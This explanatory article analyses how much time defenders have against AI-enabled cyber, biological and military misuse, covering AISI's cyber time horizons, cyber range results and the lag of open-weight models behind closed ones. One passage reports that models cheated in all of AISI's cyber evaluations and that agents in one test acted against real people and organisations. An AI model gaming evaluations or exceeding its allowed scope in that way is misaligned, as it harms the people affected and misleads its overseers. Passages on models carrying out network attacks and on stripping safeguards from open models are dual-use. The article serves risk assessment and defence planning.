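# Response times for AI-enabled biological, cyber and military misuse

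## What response time means and how it is calculated

In the study of AI misuse, response time is the time that a society, an organisation or a military commander has to react to a danger before it does damage. AI can shorten that time by letting an attacker or an armed force act faster, or by giving many more people a dangerous skill sooner. How much either change matters depends on how long the defence needs. For example, hacking software that takes six months to spread is a nuisance if hospitals can repair their systems in two months, but a disaster if the repairs take a year.

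The key quantity is the response window, which is the time between the first warning of a harmful capability or attack and the harm itself, minus the time the defence needs. A positive window means the defence is in place before the harm occurs, while the size of a negative window is how late the defence is.

### The arithmetic

In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau proposed a rule for protecting computer systems, P > D + R. A barrier is good enough if the time it holds (P) exceeds the time needed to detect an intruder (D) and respond (R). Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery robbery. The police take 20 seconds to analyse the alarm call and 20 more to reach a patrol car, which then needs one to four minutes to get to the shop. The robbers count on having about two minutes. If the shop window breaks at the first blow, P is zero and the robbers have all of D + R, or 121 seconds,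 before the police arrive. If the glass held for three minutes, the robbery would fail even if the police were no faster.

For AI misuse, both sides of the comparison have more parts:

Response window = (access + preparation) − (noticing + deciding + building + deploying)

Access is the time from the first sign that a capability exists, typically the release of a leading company's new model, until the attacker has a model that can do the same. Preparation is the time the attacker then needs to turn that model into a working attack. Defenders have to notice the capability, decide what to do about it, build a defence and put it in place. A company that has received a powerful defensive tool is no safer until it has used it. Commey (2026) writes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of when to release AI systems, that "protection only exists once they finish deploying it".

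In an example with invented numbers, a company releases a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and keeps it on its own servers. Six months later, anyone can download a comparable model. Criminals need 2 more months to build an attack around it, for a total of 8 months. Defenders take 1 month to notice, 3 to decide, and 6 to build and deploy their protection, for a total of 10. The window is 8 − 10 = −2 months, so attackers have a working method for two months before their targets are protected.

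The window would rise to zero if the decision took one month instead of three, or if the downloadable model were delayed by two months. The first change requires work from officials, while the second restricts developers and everyone who wanted the model for honest purposes. The six-month figure is invented, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the real figure for cyber skills at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. With the other numbers unchanged, that range gives a window between −4 and −1 months.

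Adding up the time each step takes is correct only when the steps happen one after another. Steps that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, as Commey points out. An attacker may also have several routes to a model, such as theft, access bought through a middleman, a rival company's release, or distillation (training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one), and will get it by the fastest. A six-month wait for a public download is therefore an upper limit for anyone who can steal the model or buy access sooner.

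A country can have a positive average window and still suffer attacks, because the earliest attackers look for the slowest defenders. Suppose the quickest criminals in the example need two weeks of preparation instead of two months, and the slowest hospital needs twelve months to build and deploy its protection instead of six. The window for that pair is 6.5 − 16 = −9.5 months.

### Months before an attack, minutes during one

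People use "response time" for two largely unrelated periods. The first is measured in months and runs from when a capability is first seen to when it is generally available. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. The second period starts when an attack begins and lasts from minutes to weeks. It covers finding and containing the intruder in a network or the first cases of an outbreak. The worked example above concerns the first period, in months, and Schwartau's robbery concerns the second, in minutes. News that AI has cut the time an attack takes from days to hours concerns only the second period and doesn't show how many months a regulator has.

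Even careful work has to mix measures of how long attacks take with measures of how long they go undetected. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) set out to grade attackers by how long they pursue a goal, using whatever evidence was available. For physical attacks, the evidence was 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, in which a quarter of the plots took 20 days or less and another quarter took 286 days or more. For computer attacks, it was the security firm Mandiant's figures for 2025, in which intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. About 42% of the intrusions lasted a week or less, and about 12% lasted more than six months.

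As Zhang says, the terrorism data cover the preparation before an incident, while Mandiant's count starts at the break-in, because earlier work leaves few traces for investigators to find. Comparing the two therefore does not show that hackers work faster than terrorists. Mandiant's interval ends when the defender notices the break-in, so it measures detection time, the D in Schwartau's rule. If the median fell, the cause could be faster attackers or better alarms, and the median alone would not be enough to tell which.

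The two timescales are connected because defences that have to work within minutes must be installed months earlier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists examples. Defences against cyberattacks include keeping backups offline and dividing a network into sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the rest. Those against biological attacks include stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics.

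### Closed and open-weight models

How long access takes depends mostly on how developers release their models. A closed model runs only through its developer's own service, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights), and the developer permanently loses those controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models itself and so has an interest in playing down this risk.

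The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of a comparable open-weight model. Attackers with no faster way to get a comparable model have to wait for the open-weight release, and defenders with access to the closed model can use it before then to strengthen their defenses. This seems to have happened in Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US firms early use of a frontier model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that access let the firms remove flaws before attackers used them, an advantage that lasts only until attackers get comparable models.

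But an open release also shortens the time defenders need. A hospital or small country that cannot get the closed model, or cannot send it sensitive data, can run an open one on its own machines. A longer lag therefore helps defenders who have early access but may hurt those who don't. Tse and colleagues do not settle the net effect of open release, since it depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than attackers gain access.

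### From a test result to harm in the world

Preparation is harder to estimate than access, because most of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from tests. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with AI than with the other resources available to them. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices using leading AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search.

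A fourfold effect on accuracy is large, but the formula requires a figure in months. The result doesn't show how much time a real group would save, or whether missing knowledge was what held the group back. The choice of participants, the time they get and the tasks they face also affect the outcome.

Tests of cyber skill have a different limitation. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range reproduces a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts inside the network, no defender responds, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model that completes the attack has shown real skill, but not the ability to break into a well-defended bank.

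Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap", and the error can go in either direction. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Defenders would then notice it late, possibly only when the first attack arrives. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firmer evidence leaves people exposed. Each month of further study adds a month to the defenders' side of the formula.

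### Lone individuals, criminals and states

The response window for a given model depends on the attacker, because attackers differ in access and preparation. A state with its own AI laboratories may not need to wait for anyone else to release a model. A lone individual usually waits until the model is available for public download, and often until someone else has made it easy to use.

The same model could save different attackers very different amounts of time, as two of Zhang's invented profiles illustrate. One is a graduate researcher in microbiology who acts alone, has less than $1,000 and is willing to spend one to six months. The other is a group of five criminals who have $50,000 to $1 million and want results within a week. The researcher already knows the subject, so AI would help mainly with planning and logistics. The criminals know how to use AI but lack knowledge of their targets,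 which a model might supply quickly.

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), a forecast for the years to 2028, predicts "capability packaging", in which skilled people sell AI-based services that others can operate. Small criminals are unlikely to become elite hackers themselves. The paper also cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which thinks only highly capable actors will get the full benefit of frontier AI in the near term. If that is right, the response window for ordinary crime closes when someone offers a convenient product built on a new model, some time after the model itself appears. That delay could be short. Tse and colleagues warn that one competent team can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone else.

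### Preparing for what will spread anyway

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that adaptation is needed because governments mostly cannot stop a dangerous model from spreading for long. It starts with the falling cost of training. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by a later count 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

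Toner argues that a government can monitor the few giant computing clusters that produce the best model at any given time. But to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from terrorists, it must monitor more and more people as that ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

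Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given that it exists and who has it. They describe a chain from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to final impact, and place three kinds of measure along it. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into giving up their passwords.

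- **Avoid:** make the harmful use harder or costlier. The company hides its staff's contact details, and the state makes punishment a credible threat.
- **Defend:** let the attempt happen but stop it from succeeding. Staff learn to recognise such emails, and very few of them can open the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy:** limit the damage after a success. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer of the stolen files cannot rely on them.

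Avoidance and defence lengthen the attacker's preparation or block the attack. When the window is already negative, only remedies remain, so they are more valuable than a reader might assume from their place at the end of the list.

A society has to assess the risks, choose among such measures, implement them and check that they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Its steps are much the same as the defenders' terms in the formula, but the framework gives no durations for them, and the time they take is a problem for the optimistic reading. In the framework's own example, smoking, effective measures came decades after people widely understood the harm.

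Toner suggests gaining time by delaying the general release of a dangerous capability somewhat, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that work can begin before the model exists. Toner concedes that the buffer may still be too short. It is also unclear how much the defences would help if they were ready in time, because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks.

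### Why military decision support is different

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends options or targets to a human decision-maker. The relevant time is how long that person has to judge the recommendation. The user is usually a state that has the system legitimately, so the open-weight lag hardly matters. Misuse includes the unlawful or reckless use of force, such as a strike based on a recommendation that no one properly checked.

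When a commander uses an AI system, the response window is the time between the system's recommendation and the moment the commander must act, minus the time a person needs to examine the recommendation. The window is negative if the system proposes targets faster than the staff can check them, even without enemy action. The software could also have the opposite effect if officers use the hours it saves for closer scrutiny.

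The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who must approve an action before it happens. Bernardi and colleagues count this as a form of defence and mention a 2023 US bill that would have required human control over nuclear launches. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A law that requires human approval can be obeyed whether the person has ten minutes or ten seconds to think.

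## How fast AI is getting better at attacking computers

The response window in cyber operations depends partly on how quickly new models gain dangerous skills, because defenders have to notice and prepare for each gain. AISI has tracked these skills since 2023. Its main measure of their growth is the cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

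### How AISI measures a time horizon

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, sets out the method.

1. AISI assembles a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Each task gets a human completion time. For just over a third of them AISI timed real experts, and for the rest it uses experts' estimates.
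2. Each model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.
3. From the success rates, AISI estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. AISI takes the models that were the best of their time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. The steepness of the curve gives the doubling time.

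The 16 minutes are how long the expert takes, and the model may take more or less time. A horizon measures how hard a task the model can finish alone, not how fast it works.

Growth with a constant doubling time follows the formula

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. Suppose H₀ is 16 minutes and the question is when models will manage tasks that take an expert eight hours. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. If d is 8 months, that takes 39 months. If d is 4.7 months, it takes 23.

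AISI has published both of those doubling times but does not offer its curve as a forecast, and the curve would have predicted progress poorly. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by May 2026 a newer model had completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt in AISI's tests.

### The estimates so far

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Dropping any single model from the data left the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

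Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then performed well above both trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, in April 2026 and gave it to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI could not tell whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

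The difference between a doubling time of 8 months and one of 4.7 months matters when planning a defence. In the ten months that the defenders in the earlier worked example need, the leading models' horizon grows 2.4-fold at the slower rate and 4.4-fold at the faster one.

Other groups have found similar rates. METR, a research non-profit, applies the same kind of measure to software engineering. AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for this work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4.0 if Mythos Preview is included. For hacking, the firm Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, cites a doubling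 time of about 5 months estimated in June 2025, when the best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes.

All of these figures depend on the starting date. Lyptus gets 9.8 months when it counts from 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 7 months for software over 2019–2025. Some of the drop in AISI's estimate could also come from a change in starting date, although Peters's figure suggests that progress was already fast in mid-2025.

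*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer cannot easily leave the skill out of a model that is good at writing software.

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* revisited the estimate and found that, for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when each task gets 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. That would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months, though the conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the comparison does.

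### Weaknesses of the measure

The token cap makes models look weaker than they are, especially the newest ones. The number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a human takes, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For frontier models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises AISI's estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare old models with new ones, and because models without a cap succeeded too often for AISI to estimate a horizon.

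A 14-hour horizon is probably beyond anything AISI tested, since the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same cap, though a difference in statistical method may explain it. For planners, estimates of the best model's time horizon in spring 2026 therefore range from 2 hours to more than the suite can measure.

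The top of the scale rests on only six tasks, and AISI has timed few humans on them. Similarly, METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows that this leaves wide uncertainty in the estimates. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

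Errors in the estimated human completion times affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. If every human time were wrong by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger experts on the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

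A more basic objection is that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Models can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon falls within the easier range. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern as software tasks, some of the recent speed-up is an artefact of models being in that range.

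Other cyber tests are also saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. The same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy noze. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training, and the 100% score doesn't show which.

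Cheating can push scores the other way. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A month later it disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The pause partly suspended one of the main public ways of noticing a new capability. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

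### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's cyber ranges test a whole attack, unlike the tasks in the narrow suite, which each test one skill. In "The Last Ones", the 20-machine corporate network described earlier, the attack ends with the theft of protected data. "Cooling Tower" involves operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. "Zero Energy", which AISI reported on in December 2026, has stronger security and no planted way in.

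| Range | Model | Reported (2026) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Strongest US closed models | July | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | April | none |
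| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. The average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" is steadier evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports an average of 16 out of 32 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for the early Mythos Preview. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 in a joint UK–US test, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability. The number of tokens a model can use also matters, since no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million.

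AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved this hardened cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, so luck cannot explain the results. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The models received a goal but no hints, and they ran their own experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

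The ranges mainly lack defence. Neither "The Last Ones" nor "Cooling Tower" runs defensive software. Zero Energy did run automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the results show what the models can do without them. An ordinary customer would have to get past those safeguards first.

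Attacks are harder when the attacker has to stay hidden, and AI seems to be improving more slowly at this. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The security firm Irregular later compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives the newer model 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%, but the two models scored almost the same on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Zero Energy lacked some protections. These findings suggest that a network monitored by staff still has an advantage that completion rates don't measure. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues for adding active defenders to such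 tests.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted access, saying that attackers could otherwise use it before defenders had repaired critical software. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement a marketing stunt. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. That last claim is central to the dispute, because restricting the new model protects nobody if older models could already do the same work.

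Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion for each skill. For exploiting known flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch regards this as a clear jump.

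The evidence that AI is getting better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws ran 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, as Mythos Preview arrived. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of model credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same credits. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thinks the model's real advantage at finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms overall and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves human checking time.

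Some of the disagreement came from people testing different versions of Mythos Preview. AISI's first comparison used an early version, which scored 68.6% on expert-level tasks against 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a difference within the margin of error. Project Glasswing's members received a stronger version. The models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, which hid the gap between them.

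Observers who took the danger seriously disagreed about the size of the jump. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin told critics of his explainer video that he was "50/50" on whether they were right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was on trend given its larger size and the time elapsed, but that it had crossed a threshold at which its cyber skills became frightening. His view is compatible with Epoch's, because a model that follows the trend can still be dangerous.

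Anthropic's estimate of its own lead was less accurate. It had expected another company to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, but AISI published its GPT-5.5 results 23 days after the Mythos announcement. Although Epoch still ranks the stronger Mythos version well ahead at exploiting flaws, the gap on its index is about four months of progress.

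## How long before anyone can download a comparable model

OpenAI caught up with the early Mythos Preview within weeks, but its model was closed too. Most criminals have to wait longer, because they need an open-weight model.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, testers find an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then count the months between their releases. AISI did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in June. On 70 tasks from the narrow suite, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, a lag of 4 months. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost 7 months. AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these two results. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released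 between January and September 2025.

The measured lag can vary a lot between tests. V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, for a lag of 5 months. On the range "The Last Ones", it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model may stall on them because it handles long tasks poorly rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

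The hardest part of measuring the lag is deciding which earlier closed model an open-weight model matches. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index of ability, on which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The confidence interval, 148 to 159, includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The score alone is therefore consistent with a lag of eight months or no lag at all. Some of the error is probably common to all the models, so comparisons between them are probably more reliable than the interval suggests. Averaging over many models also reduces the uncertainty.

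*How far behind are open models?* uses a slightly different method, recording when the first closed model and the first open model pass a given score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed one threshold in September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed it 4.3 months later. The first model past a threshold has often had some luck, a problem known as the "winner's curse". Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky score, which can make the lag look too long.

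It is also unclear whether the 4.3-month lag applies to September 2024 or January 2025. Defenders want to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, but nobody can measure that until an open-weight model catches up, so every published lag is about the past. AISI warned in July that its figure did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

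### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, using the same cyber index that Epoch applied to Mythos Preview. The best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160, which places it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

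March and April are six to seven months before October, but GLM-5.3 was not new in October. Z.AI had announced it in mid-August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The lag is about four to six months if it is measured to the release of the weights, as AISI would measure it, and this removes most of the disagreement with AISI. Epoch's figure is the age of the technology that anyone could download in October. It grows by a month every month until a better open model appears, then drops.

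The mix of tests probably matters too. Epoch's cyber index consists mostly of benchmarks for building exploits (working attacks on known flaws), which open models have been weak at. AISI's narrow suite covers a wider set of skills, including cryptography and taking software apart to see how it works.

For AI ability in general, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four. Those figures suggest open models are further behind at hacking than at other things. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which it judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release (CAISI, 2026). According to a summary by Tabbit, GLM-5.2 most closely matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking.

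| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months, counted from October |
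| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | average since January | various | 4 months |

For cyber skills in 2026, a planner can reasonably assume a lag of 4 to 7 months before anyone can download a comparable model. There is too little data to tell whether downloadable models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week and found that it performed well below the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026). It never gained full control of the target, while the American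 models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

On the range at least, these large gaps correspond to only a few months. In AISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6, a February model, had averaged 16 steps, and the early Mythos Preview, announced in April, had averaged 22. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind, well within AISI's estimate. It was so many steps behind because closed models had improved so much in the spring. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts and was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which was one month older and averaged 11 steps.

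Kimi K3's weakness at exploits may have a separate cause. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it partly by distillation from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers to them would be rare in the copied material. Kimi K3 could therefore match Western models on ordinary benchmarks without acquiring their skill at exploits. If this hypothesis is right, the filters that closed developers use against criminals also slow down competitors who copy their models.

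Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in late October. Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model's hacking ability, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-driven attacks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the change unusually frank for a product launch, but notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures until the weights were released.

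AISI then compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar results on three new ranges, all with stronger security than the older ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

- **Doing Life** is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the attacker starts inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. They reached steps 20 and 19 on average.
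- **Doing Life Advanced** starts the attacker outside, with no passwords and one deliberately vulnerable website to aim at. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though its average progress was comparable.
- **Zero Energy**, the hardened range that GPT-6 Astra solved every time, defeated both models in all 12 of their attempts.

With so few runs, one model could be noticeably better than the other without the test showing it. The similar averages are better evidence of a match than the counts of completed attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released about five months after, so AISI concluded that the lag had stayed about the same.

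Moonshot's cut was meant to reduce the model's ability to write exploits, which AISI did not test, so the result doesn't show that the cut failed. No one published a comparison with a version trained on the full data, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the cut clearly did not make the model harmless, since the model could still break into a lightly defended network and work its way through it.

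One likely reason is that attacks on networks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with far more training of this kind, across hundreds of fields. The new model scored 65.7% on one benchmark of practical computer work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. If hacking skill is a by-product of such gains, as AISI has suggested, a developer that removes hacking data while improving everything else may lower one skill and raise another. People who download the weights can also train the model further, which may restore a skill the developer left out.

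### What an attack costs, and what the models refuse

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run than the closed models they match. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so real costs may differ.

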